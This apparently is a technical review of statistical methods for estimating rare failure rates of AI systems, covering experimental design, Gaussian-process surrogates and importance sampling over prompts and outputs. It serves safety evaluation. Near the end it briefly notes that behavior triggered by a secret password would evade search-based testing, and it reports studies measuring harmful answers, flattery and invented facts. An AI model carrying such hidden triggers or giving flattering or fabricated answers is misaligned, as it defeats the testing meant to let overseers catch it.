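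Their alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), draws a random input from the distribution that matters and asks how much a new label would reveal about that input's label:

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y\*)]

Here, I is mutual information, y is the label of the candidate x, y\* is the label of the random input, and the average is over random inputs.

In a simulated classification task with two-dimensional inputs, a pool of 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did far worse than random selection. It kept selecting points at the edges of the pool, and it did worse with larger pools because they contained more such points. EPIG did well on the same pool. On images of handwritten digits, EPIG's advantage was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of that advantage even when it had to use the pool to approximate the target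 distribution.

Deployment traffic is the natural target distribution for a failure rate, but even with this target, EPIG measures how much a test helps predict the outcome of one random request, rather than how much it reduces uncertainty about p. In the group model, a test in group h helps predict a random request only if that request falls in the same group, which has probability W_h. Two outcomes from the same group share about 1/(2n_h²) nats of information, so the EPIG of a test is about W_h/(2n_h²). Always choosing the test with the highest EPIG makes the number of tests in each group proportional to √W_h, whatever the failure rates. The table shows how each target divides the tests in the three-group example.

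| Target | Everyday | Sensitive | Flagged | Variance relative to Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure rate | 18% | 18% | 64% | 1 |
| Each group's own rate | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Outcome of a random request | 70% | 22% | 7% | 5.7 |
| Plain random testing, for comparison | 90% | 9% | 1% | 41 |

These are the divisions that each target approaches once every group has had several failures, but 100,000 tests would almost never produce that many among everyday requests. The ranking still makes sense, because predicting individual outcomes well depends mostly on everyday requests, which are the majority, while the total rate depends mainly on the 1% of requests that the filter flags.

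### Designing for a stated goal

Choosing experiments by their EIG about the total rate is an instance of goal-oriented design, which scores an experiment by what it reveals about a chosen function z of the parameters. *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older theorem that an experiment never provides more information about z than about the parameters. The two are equal when each value of z corresponds to exactly one value of the parameters.

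When z loses some of the detail in the parameters, the best experiment for learning z can differ from the best one for learning the parameters. In one test problem, the experimenter chooses a setting between 0 and 1 for a noisy measurement of a single unknown. A setting of 1.0 gave the most information about the unknown, while 0.2 gave the most about a bell-shaped function of it. That function takes the same value at two different points, so the experimenter doesn't need to tell them apart.

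Zhong and colleagues also placed a sensor in a simulated square field, one unit wide, where a contaminant spreads from an unknown source. The best positions for locating the source formed a ring about 0.2 units from the center. When the goal was to predict the later concentration near a particular corner, the best position shifted toward that corner.

Even the right quantity leaves open which errors matter. Variance and EIG about p treat a posterior that stretches toward high rates no differently from one that stretches equally far toward low rates. For a dangerous behavior, the high side is usually worse. Jakeman, White and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, let the experimenter state such preferences at three points:

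1. For a given set of results, how to measure the remaining uncertainty in each prediction, perhaps with more weight on high values.
2. How to combine several predictions, from a plain average to the single worst one.
3. How to combine the possible sets of results, from a plain average to only the most unfavorable ones.

Average value-at-risk, the mean over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst tenth, is a common choice for the second and third points. For failure rates, the third point covers the chance that a campaign turns out uninformative, for example because an important group shows no failures and its rate remains poorly bounded.

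Jakeman and colleagues tested five goal-oriented criteria on a simulated water channel with 50 possible sensor positions and 20 downstream points where they wanted to predict contamination. Designs based on these criteria put up to about 72% of the measurement budget on one sensor that received essentially none in the design that maximized EIG about the source. The EIG design also predicted downstream contamination much worse than the goal-oriented designs did. According to the abstract, it was statistically indistinguishable from random placement, but in the detailed results it was close to the best of the random placements. Choosing the wrong risk preference did less harm, but still left the preferred criterion up to 20% to 25% from its best value.

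### The rate, its logarithm or a threshold

A test has the same EIG for p as for log p, because each determines the other. Different goals can favor different tests when the tester measures success by squared error or only wants to know whether p exceeds a threshold.

Suppose p is equally likely to be one in a billion, one in 100 million, one in 10 million or one in a million. Campaign A would reveal whether p is one of the two lower values or the two higher ones. Campaign B would reveal only whether p is the highest value.

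| Measure of success | Campaign A | Campaign B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG about p, in bits | 1.00 | 0.81 | A |
| EIG about log p, in bits | 1.00 | 0.81 | A |
| Remaining variance of log₁₀ p | 0.25 | 0.50 | A |
| Typical remaining error in p, per million | 0.32 | 0.04 | B |
| EIG about whether p exceeds 1 in 3 million, in bits | 0.31 | 0.81 | B |

Squared error in p depends almost entirely on the highest value, because the other three are all close to zero on that scale. Squared error in log p penalizes a tenfold error equally at every value of p. With the threshold at one in 3 million, campaign B settles whether p is above it. If the threshold were one in 30 million, campaign A would settle this and B would provide 0.31 bits.

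A developer with a fixed release threshold should therefore target whether p exceeds that threshold. A developer who expects to apply the estimate to services of very different sizes has more reason to target log p, because relative error matters more to them. These targets conflict less once the posterior for p is narrow compared with p itself, because a small change in log p is then a small proportional change in p.

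### Computing EIG

The Beta and normal examples have exact or simple approximate formulas for EIG. Most realistic models don't, so testers estimate it by simulation. The standard method, nested Monte Carlo, works as follows.

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior and simulate a result y from it.
2. Calculate the probability of y given that θ.
3. Draw M fresh values of θ from the prior and average the probability of y over them, which estimates the overall probability of y.
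4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.
5. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the logarithms.

The inner average in step 3 is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the method tends to overestimate EIG. Huan and colleagues report that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M and that the best M grows in proportion to √N. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo. More elaborate versions of the method match the ordinary Monte Carlo rate.

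For a rare event, both the bias and the noise can easily exceed the quantity being estimated. In the Beta(1, 999) example, only one simulated result in 1,000 is a failure, and failures account for nearly all of the average. Even with a perfect inner average, estimating the EIG to within 10% would take about 460,000 simulated tests.

A pass-or-fail test has only two possible results, which allows a much better method. The tester adds up the contributions of both results, weighted by their probabilities, instead of simulating one, and uses the same draws of θ throughout. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator. Its error falls at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate, and in the Beta example, about 260 draws of θ are enough for 10% precision.

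The shortcut applies to information about all the parameters together. For a goal such as the total rate, the tester again needs an inner calculation to find the distribution of the goal after each possible result. Zhong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each candidate design and drew 1,000 posterior samples for each dataset. They then had to smooth those samples into a density, and too little smoothing inflated the EIG estimate.

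### Looking more than one test ahead

The usual sequential procedure is to greedily choose the test with the highest EIG, run it, update the posterior and repeat. This is often reasonable when the goal is to learn about the rates themselves. If results are independent once the rates are known, repeating a kind of test brings diminishing returns, so a test with low EIG now won't become valuable through repetition.

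The procedure can stop too early when the goal is a decision. Suppose a developer will hold back a model unless its expected failure rate is below one in 10,000, and the prior is again Beta(1, 999). The expected rate is one in 1,001 after one pass and two in 1,001 after one failure. The model stays on hold either way, so a rule that values each test by its effect on the decision gives the next test a value of zero and stops. Yet just over 9,000 consecutive passes would bring the expected rate below one in 10,000, and this has about a 10% chance of happening under this prior. A stopping rule based on EIG can also stop too early. For example, a rule that stops when the next test's EIG is below 0.001 bits would stop before the first test.

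A simple remedy is to value tests in batches. The developer can then weigh the cost of 9,001 tests against a 10% chance of being able to release the model. Batches also help with ranking, because the difference in value between 10,000 tests in one group and 10,000 in another is easier to estimate than the difference between single tests that each yield a few ten-thousandths of a bit.

Batches don't help when one test makes another possible. An auditor may first need to learn how to get an agent into a situation where the target behavior could occur. Those early steps produce no failures and little immediate information, but the later tests depend on them. Full lookahead would choose each test by considering every possible continuation, but the number of continuations grows very quickly. With three groups and two possible results per test, ten tests have about 60 million possible histories.

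Learned policies move this computation to a training phase. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Deep Adaptive Design, which trains a program on simulated campaigns to choose the next test directly from the results so far. The training goal is the total expected information gain over a campaign, which is the sum of the expected gains at each step. Because this total is hard to calculate, the method maximizes a lower bound on it. The bound compares how well a simulated campaign's true parameters explain its results with how well L other draws from the prior explain them. It cannot exceed log(L + 1), so it underestimates large gains when L is small.

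Both recent studies train language models to ask informative questions in Twenty Questions, the game of identifying a hidden object from yes-or-no answers. Hartmann and colleagues more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters. In two of four settings, their method beat a competitor that estimates EIG before every question, and it used less than a twenty-fifth of the computing resources to run. It rewards only the information gained from the next question and success within three questions. Kriz and colleagues also reward information from later questions, and report that this can help when a good first step has little immediate value.

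Twenty Questions is a much easier setting for such methods than rare failures. A good question splits the remaining possibilities in half and yields close to one bit, over 1,600 times the expected information from a test in the Beta(1, 999) example. Neither study tried to estimate a failure rate. Suppose a policy trained on simulated campaigns of 100 tests, with failure rates drawn from that prior. About 91% of the campaigns would contain no failures, and a reward based on each campaign's results would come mostly from the other 9%. Kriz and colleagues avoid some of this noise by averaging the reward over all possible answers at each step, and their models learned better with that reward than with one based on the answer received.

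## Choosing tests with a statistical model of where failures lie

A surrogate model is a statistical model that is fitted to the tests run so far and predicts the result of every test not yet run. It takes little compute to run, and it can distinguish between prompts that dividing them into groups would treat alike. Each new test also improves its predictions for similar inputs, whereas a test in one group gives no information about the other groups.

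Engineers developed this approach for simulators that can take hours per run. Such a simulator takes a few numbers as its input x, such as a speed and an angle, and returns a severity score f(x). The input fails if its score is above a threshold u. Most of these simulators are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same score and q(x) is either 0 or 1. The failure rate p is then the share of inputs that fail, weighted by how often each input occurs in use.

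### Gaussian processes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its defining property is that the function's values at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that the tester specifies it with two ingredients. The mean function is the tester's guess at f before any tests. The kernel gives the covariance between the scores at two inputs, and a common choice is

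k = σ₀² exp(−d²/(2ℓ²))

where d is the distance between the inputs, σ₀² is the variance before any tests, and the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of a test reaches. Testers usually choose σ₀ and ℓ to make the observed scores as probable as possible.

Suppose the mean is zero, σ₀ and ℓ are both 1, the threshold is 2, and a single test returns a score of 1.5. The predicted score at distance d from that test is then normal with mean 1.5k and variance 1 − k².

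| Distance from the test | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 3.5% |
| Very large | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |

The test passed, but its score was close to the threshold, which raised the estimated probability of failure on nearby tests. Recording only "pass" would have lost that information.

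### Stepwise uncertainty reduction

Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability*, use such a surrogate to choose tests one at a time. Let r_n(x) be the surrogate's probability that input x fails, given the first n tests. If the predicted score has mean m_n(x) and standard deviation s_n(x), then r_n(x) = Φ((m_n(x) − u)/s_n(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The procedure has five steps:

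1. Run a few tests spread evenly over the input space. A common rule of thumb is ten per input dimension.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Draw a large sample of inputs from the distribution in use and calculate r_n(x) for each. The average is the current estimate of p.
4. For each candidate input, consider the scores it might return, update the surrogate for each one, and calculate how much uncertainty about p would remain on average.
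5. Run the candidate that would leave the least uncertainty, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

The ideal measure of remaining uncertainty in step 4 is the expected squared error of the next estimate:

J_n(x) = E_n[(p − p̂_(n+1))² | the next test is at x]

This is a goal-oriented design that uses variance instead of entropy. Bect and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate J_n, so they minimize an upper bound on it. Their simplest bound uses r(1 − r), the variance of an input's pass-or-fail status, which is zero when the status is certain under the surrogate and largest when r is one half. The bound is the average of this variance over the inputs in use, as expected after the next test.

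One trial of the method used a standard problem from structural engineering, with two inputs and a failure rate of about 0.4%. After ten initial tests, the best version needed 16 more on average to come within 10% of the failure rate in a sample of 30,000 inputs and stay there, and 36 more to stay within 1%. Plain random testing would need about 25,000 tests for a relative standard error of 10%. A much simpler rule, which tests the input whose status is most uncertain, needed 21 more tests for the 10% target and the same 36 for the 1% target. On this problem, most of the saving came from the surrogate, and the more elaborate rule for choosing tests added little.

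Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, study procedures that choose each test as if it were the last. They prove that if the true function is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, then with probability one the variance of p falls to zero and the estimate converges to the true rate, so the procedure does not get stuck with an error it never corrects. The proof uses the fact that another test never increases the expected remaining uncertainty and that, for these criteria, the uncertainty must already be zero if no possible test would reduce it. The theorem does not establish how fast the estimate converges, and estimates from evenly spread tests also converge, so the case for choosing tests adaptively depends on experiments.

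### Testing near the boundary

In a deterministic system, a test is most informative where the surrogate cannot predict its result. If r is 0.001 or 0.999, the tester is already nearly certain of the result. At the predicted boundary between passing and failing inputs, r is one half, and because the function is smooth, a result there also moves the boundary for neighboring inputs. Neyman allocation similarly assigns hardly any tests to a group in which every prompt fails, because that group has no variance.

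It also matters how often a boundary input occurs in use. If two inputs have independent standard normal distributions, their joint probability density is about 3,000 times higher at a distance of 3 from the center than at a distance of 5. If the boundary passes through both distances, an error in the far part affects p about 3,000 times less than an error of the same area in the near part, so tests on the far part do little to improve the estimate of p. Stepwise uncertainty reduction accounts for this by averaging over the inputs in use.

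The entropy-based contour locator does not. Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, score each input by the entropy of its predicted result:

ECL(x) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The score is highest at the predicted boundary. It is quick to calculate because it depends only on the prediction at x, with no averaging over other inputs. Always choosing the input with the highest score could concentrate the tests in one place, so the method draws a small random set of candidates, picks the one with the highest score and climbs from there to the nearest peak. On a problem with six inputs, choosing the tests took 4.4 minutes, compared with between 59 and 428 minutes for six rival methods. The contour locator's error in estimating the size of the failure region was also nearly ten times smaller than theirs.

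### Finishing with real tests

Averaging the surrogate's predictions would carry its errors into the estimate, so Cole and colleagues use the surrogate only to decide where to run a final round of real tests. They run the surrogate on millions of inputs drawn from the distribution in use, fit a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted failures, and draw the final tests from that mixture. They then use importance sampling, reweighting the real results to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution.

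In the hardest case, the failure rate was about one in 100,000. The method used 500 tests to train the surrogate and 500 in the final round, and over 30 repetitions the estimates centered on the true rate. A thousand plain random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding even one failure. Choosing the training tests adaptively was essential, because surrogates trained on evenly spread tests predicted few or no failures, which led to estimates of zero.

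In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) observe that searching for the boundary between failures and non-failures soon stops improving the estimate, so they end the search when two successive updates to the estimate are smaller than the sampling error. They then draw a large sample from the distribution of inputs in use, test the inputs whose outcomes are most uncertain, and use the surrogate's predictions for the rest. Because the final tests all come from this sample, few are run on boundary inputs that are unlikely in use.

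They compared the methods on four functions with failure rates between one in 100,000 and about four in 10,000, using 150 to 600 tests. Importance sampling gave estimates that were about right on average but varied much more between repetitions. The two-stage method also beat continued boundary search on three of the four functions. On a simulated aircraft wing with seven inputs, two independent runs of 500 tests gave similar estimates, 3.37 and 3.43 in 10,000.

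The two-stage method has lower variability, but if the surrogate confidently classifies a failing region as safe, the method runs no final tests there and the error remains. Importance sampling is unbiased if every failing input has some chance of selection, but a few hundred draws will usually miss a region that is very unlikely to be selected.

### Bayesian Safety Validation

Many systems report only whether they failed, without a severity score. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, handle this case by fitting a Gaussian process to transformed pass-or-fail results, which gives a predicted failure probability r(x) and an uncertainty s(x). Let w(x) be the operational likelihood, meaning how likely x is in use. In each round t, the method runs three tests, one from each of these acquisition rules:

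- **Exploration** picks the input with the largest s(x) · w(x)^(1/(at)), where a is a constant.
- **Boundary refinement** picks the input with the largest [r(x)(1 − r(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] · w(x)^(1/(at)).
- **Failure sampling** draws an input at random in proportion to w(x), from the region where r(x) + 0.1 s(x) is at least one half.

Because of the exponent, the first two rules give likely inputs more weight early on and weight all inputs almost equally later. With a set to 1, a 3,000-fold difference in likelihood produces a 3,000-fold difference in weight in the first round but only about a 2.2-fold difference in the tenth. This suits the researchers' additional aim of mapping every failure region. If the only aim is to estimate p, however, many later tests are used on inputs that hardly affect the estimate.

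Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems, each with two inputs and a known failure rate. The table compares its relative error after 999 tests with the errors of the same surrogate trained on evenly spread or uniformly random tests.

| Failure regions | Three acquisition rules | Other ways of choosing tests |
|---|---|---|
| One region, shaped like the runway detector's | 0.7% | 26–58% |
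| Two separate squares | 0.7% | 17–27% |
| Three separate curved regions | 0.1% | 0.3–10% |

With 90 tests on the two squares, boundary refinement alone had an error of 94%, since it can keep refining one region and never find the other. Failure sampling alone had an error of 22%, exploration alone 4.4%, and all three together 3.6%.

The main application was a neural network that finds runways in camera images for an autonomous aircraft. The researchers generated the images in a flight simulator, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and counted a missed runway as a failure. Of 999 tests, 571 failed, compared with about 6 expected from plain random testing. The estimated failure rate was 0.58%. The estimate settled after about 400 tests, but the true rate was unknown, so this does not show that the estimate was correct. Checking it with plain random testing, to a relative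 standard error of 10%, would have taken about 17,000 tests.

For deterministic systems like this one, the final estimate reweights the surrogate's predictions on a grid of inputs. For systems whose responses are random, Moss and colleagues reweight the real test results instead. They tried that version on a simulated agent with one input and a failure rate of about 4 in 10,000, and about 9% of the tests the method chose produced failures.

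### From simulators to prompts

These four studies tested mathematical functions, engineering simulators and a simulated agent, with at most seven inputs. None tested a language model, so the reductions in testing they report are not direct evidence of how well the methods would work on prompts.

A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs. For prompts, the tester could compute it from embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With 1,000 numbers per prompt, the rule of ten initial tests per dimension would require 10,000 tests before the adaptive stage began. Distances are also less useful with so many dimensions. If the numbers were independent and normally distributed, the squared distance between two random points would have a standard deviation equal to 100% of its mean in two dimensions but only 4.5% in 1,000, so each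 test would be about equally relevant to every other prompt. Real embeddings have more structure than this because prompts cluster by topic, but editing a few words can still turn a refused request into an answered one while barely changing the embedding.

The runway study suggests a way around the problem. Its images contained many pixels, but the researchers searched over only two settings that generated them. A tester could similarly describe prompts by a few features, such as topic, language and length. Prompts with the same features would still differ in other ways, which the surrogate would have to treat as noise.

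It matters less that prompts are discrete, because the tester can choose from a fixed pool of real prompts. But if one prompt in a million fails, the pool needs about 100 million prompts to represent the failure rate with a relative standard error of 10%. The slowest surrogate that Booth and Renganathan used took just over ten minutes per million predictions, or about 17 hours for a pool of that size. That could still take much less compute than running the language model on every prompt.

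Random answers cause a more basic problem, because a prompt may fail only some of the time. Suppose 1% of prompts each fail 1% of the time and the rest never fail. The failure rate p is then one in 10,000, but a method that counts the prompts with a predicted failure probability above one half would estimate it as zero, even with perfect predictions. The tester should instead average the predicted failure probability q(x) over the prompts. The entropy score is also misleading, because it is highest for a prompt known to fail exactly half the time, though testing that prompt again would teach the tester nothing. A better score would measure the remaining uncertainty about q(x), weighted by how often the prompt occurs. Booth and Renganathan leave systems with random responses to future work.

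If the tester can list the dangerous outputs and read their log-probabilities, log q(x) is a deterministic score that a Gaussian process can model. The estimate of p is then sensitive to the Gaussian process's uncertainty. If its prediction for log q(x) is normal with a standard deviation of 2 in natural-log units, the expected value of q(x) is e², or about 7.4, times its median. Much of the estimate could therefore come from the assumed shape of the Gaussian process's errors.

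The surrogate also needs some failures, or at least some high scores, to learn from. Booth and Renganathan trained one only on inputs drawn from the distribution in use. Almost none of those inputs were near the failure region, and the first fits were so poor that later tests could not correct them. Engineers avoid this by spreading the initial tests over the whole input space, but there is no obvious way to do that evenly for all possible prompts. A tester could instead start with failures from red teaming or, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated humanoid, from weaker versions of the same system.

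Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier gives some idea of how well a statistical model can predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. For Gemma, its top-ranked tenth of prompts held only about 1.9 times as many later failures as a random tenth would. In the runway study, failures were about 100 times as common as under plain random testing. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the classifier's result is a reason not to use a surrogate's predictions as the final estimate for a language model. A weak surrogate can still help choose which prompts to test more often, provided the estimate comes from the language model's real answers and corrects for how the prompts were chosen.

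## Importance sampling and the choice of a proposal

Importance sampling can give an unbiased estimate of p even when the tester uses a weak surrogate to choose prompts. The tester draws prompts from a proposal, a distribution in which failures are more common than in real use, and then weights each failure to correct for how likely its prompt is under the proposal.

### How reweighting works

Let D(x) be the probability of prompt x in use and G(x) its probability under the proposal. The tester draws n prompts from G, samples one answer to each, and records c = 1 for a failure and c = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

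p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(x_i)c_i, where w(x) = D(x)/G(x)

If the proposal makes a prompt 100 times as common as it is in use, each failure on that prompt counts for one hundredth.

To check for bias, average a single term over the proposal. Prompt x comes up with probability G(x), fails with probability q(x), and adds D(x)/G(x) when it fails:

Σ G(x) · [D(x)/G(x)] · q(x) = Σ D(x)q(x) = p

G cancels in the expectation, so the estimate is unbiased as long as G(x) is positive for every prompt x that occurs in use and can fail. Statisticians call this the support condition. If G(x) = 0 for such a prompt, the tester never samples it, and the estimate leaves out its contribution to p. A tester who doesn't know which prompts can fail can meet the condition by giving every prompt a positive probability of being sampled.

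The choice of proposal otherwise affects only the variance:

Var(p̂) = (1/n)[Σ D(x)²q(x)/G(x) − p²]

### The best proposal

Suppose first that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so q(x) is either 0 or 1. The best proposal draws only failing prompts, in proportion to how often they occur in use: G(x) = D(x)q(x)/p. Every test then fails and every weight equals p, so a single test would give the exact rate. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because constructing it requires knowing which prompts fail, but practical proposals are designed to approximate it.

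When answers are random, the best proposal is different. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits the square of a sum of products, gives

(Σ D√q)² = (Σ (D√q/√G) · √G)² ≤ (Σ D²q/G) · (Σ G) = Σ D²q/G

The last step holds because the proposal's probabilities add up to 1. The left side doesn't depend on G, and the two sides are equal when G(x) is proportional to D(x)√q(x), so this choice of G minimizes the right side. Uesato and colleagues give this proof and point out that the square root appears because the tester controls the starting situation but not the remaining randomness. If q(x) is always 0 or 1, then √q = q and the rule reduces to the deterministic one.

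If every prompt has some chance of failing, drawing prompts in proportion to D(x)q(x), which is how they are distributed among real failures, gives a variance of p(1 − p)/n, the same as plain random testing. In the earlier example with everyday, sensitive and flagged requests, this proposal would put 99% of 100,000 tests on flagged requests. In about 99% of campaigns, all failures would be on flagged requests, and the estimate would usually be within a few percent of the true rate. About one campaign in 110 would include a failure on a sensitive request, which would double the estimate. About one in 110,000 would include a failure on an everyday request, which would add 100 times the true rate to the estimate. These rare failures on everyday requests account for 90% of the variance.

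The square-root rule divides the tests among the three groups as Neyman allocation did. It is Neyman allocation with every prompt as its own group and the number of groups growing without limit, where D(x) replaces the share of traffic and √q(x) replaces the standard deviation. The two rules differ only for prompts that fail often. A prompt that always fails needs almost no tests under Neyman allocation. Importance sampling leaves the number of tests on each prompt to chance, so such a prompt adds variance and gets the most tests relative to its traffic.

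Choosing a proposal is therefore a design problem. The tester must learn roughly where q(x) is high before the main tests begin, and every test used for learning leaves one fewer for the estimate. A tester who repeats the plug-in mistake from stratified sampling, setting q(x) to zero wherever a pilot found no failures, will violate the support condition.

### Proposals learned from weaker agents

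Uesato and colleagues learned q(x) from records of the agent's training, when it failed more often. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

They justify this with a simple model in which the probability of failure is g(x) · h, where g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the weakness of the agent. A version that fails 1,000 times as often as the finished agent provides examples for learning g 1,000 times as fast. An error in h multiplies every prediction by the same constant, which cancels in the estimate, so only the relative risk of different situations has to carry over from the weak agent to the strong one.

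With f(x) as the predicted failure probability, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a starting situation from the distribution in use.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.
3. Run the agent from that situation. Record 1/√f(x) if it fails and 0 if it does not.
4. After all the runs, average the recorded values and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of fresh draws.

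The tester can sample from D without having a formula for it, so the prompts can come from real traffic. Discarded prompts take little compute because only the predictor has to process them. In the three-group example, the tester would keep only about one prompt in 640 even with a perfect predictor, or one in 64 if every acceptance probability were multiplied by ten.

The researchers also tested a simulated car on tracks described by 12 numbers, counting any collision with a wall as a failure. Estimating the car's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 guided runs, compared with 11,000 random ones. Guiding the runs reduced the number needed about 15-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid, which failed much less often. They measured the reference rates with 5 million random runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid.

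They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. Plain random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method quickly found failures in the weaker versions and selected a version more than three times as reliable.

### Why weights degrade over long outputs

If no prompt makes the model fail more than once in 10,000 answers, no proposal over prompts can raise the failure rate above that. The tester then needs a proposal over answers, such as an altered copy of the model that fails more often.

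A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of an answer y is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is a product too:

w(y) = Π M(y_t | earlier tokens)/A(y_t | earlier tokens)

Here M is the original model's probability and A is the altered copy's. Small per-token differences multiply, so if M exceeds A by 10% at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million.

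The Kullback-Leibler divergence turns these products into sums. For a fixed prompt, the ideal proposal is the original model restricted to its failures. Let L be the divergence, in nats, from this ideal proposal to the one the tester uses. L is the average, over the original model's failures, of the log of the ideal proposal's probability divided by the tester's. Each token adds its average divergence to L.

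Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that an accurate estimate of a rare event takes roughly e^L samples. The average relative error is small with e^(L+t) samples when t is large compared with the spread of the log ratios. With e^(L−t) samples, the estimate is almost always too low, because most of p comes from outputs that the proposal hardly ever produces.

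Suppose answers are 200 tokens long and the proposal diverges from the ideal by 0.05 nats per token, which is about the divergence between a 50–50 choice of two words and a 35–65 choice. The total divergence is then 10 nats, so the estimate needs about e^10, or 22,000, samples. With 400-token answers, it needs e^20, or about 485 million.

The estimate only starts to become useful at 22,000 samples. If each token is an independent two-way choice of this kind, the log ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.5 across failures. About half of p then comes from failures that most campaigns of 22,000 samples would miss. With two million samples, that share is still about a sixth. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for such cases. As the problem gets harder, the estimate converges to the true rate if and only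 if w/p for a failure drawn at random from the original model becomes negligible compared with n.

Variance gives a larger estimate of the required sample size. In the 200-token example, a relative standard error of 100% would take about 485 million samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that variance often overstates the sample size needed. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that a few enormous weights dominate the variance, whereas L averages the logarithms of the weights. The variance can be infinite even when L is finite.

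The theorem also shows when a proposal is worth using. Plain random testing uses the original model as the proposal. The ideal proposal makes every failure 1/p times as likely as the original model does, so for plain testing L = ln(1/p) and e^L = 1/p. For a rate of one in a million, L is 13.8 nats, and another proposal helps only if its divergence is smaller. Its divergence must therefore average less than 0.069 nats per token over 200 tokens, or less than 0.0014 nats per token over an agent's run of 10,000 tokens.

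A proposal that fits well can make extremely rare events easy to estimate. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10^−17. If the tester simulates a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweights, L is only about 1.6 nats, and about 500 simulations give a relative standard error of 10%. (The worked example in the 2015 paper puts the probability near 10^−45 and the required sample near 10^28. Both figures are wrong, but the theorem does not depend on them.)

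### Searching for prompts in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to the prompts of three small language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight prompt distributions, including random English words and fragments of Python code, with every token drawn independently. The target behavior was a particular token being the model's most likely next token. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution and model, and chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had about 65,000 model runs, too few for plain random testing to find most of the target tokens even once.

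The study tested two proposals. One sampled tokens independently but favored those that the model's gradients suggested would raise the target's score. The other used a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it could find tokens that matter only in combination.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the rate without finding any failures. It runs ordinary random prompts, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores, and calculates how often the fitted distribution would produce the target. The better version split each activation into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them into 4.3 billion artificial samples.

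The table gives the average loss, defined as p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. An estimate that is 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high has a loss of about 1.48, and one that is 5.3 times too low or 36 times too high has a loss of about 2.62.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
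| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and the random walk's advantage on the largest model suggests that combinations of tokens mattered more there. However, these losses make all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so the researchers corrected each method's output with a curve fitted to the known rates of other tokens, and a tester measuring an unknown danger would have no known rates for fitting such a curve.

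Wu and Hilton also describe a case where importance sampling would fail but another approach would work. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its prompt, finding a prompt that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Dangerous behavior triggered by a secret password would be similarly hard to find by search.

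### Estimating the risk of individual prompts

Angell and colleagues estimated q(x) for individual requests using altered copies of each model that gave harmful answers more readily. To control the weights, they blended the two models' probabilities at each token and switched back to the original model partway through an answer. After the switch, tokens are sampled with the same probabilities the original model gives them, so they don't affect the weight.

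Altering the model more strongly produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven. To choose how strongly to alter it, the researchers drew answers using random settings, reweighted the harmful ones, and selected the setting under which those answers were most probable. This choice minimizes an estimate of L. They selected the setting using 10% of the 313 harmful requests and then used it for all 313.

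The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers also measured flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. The advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

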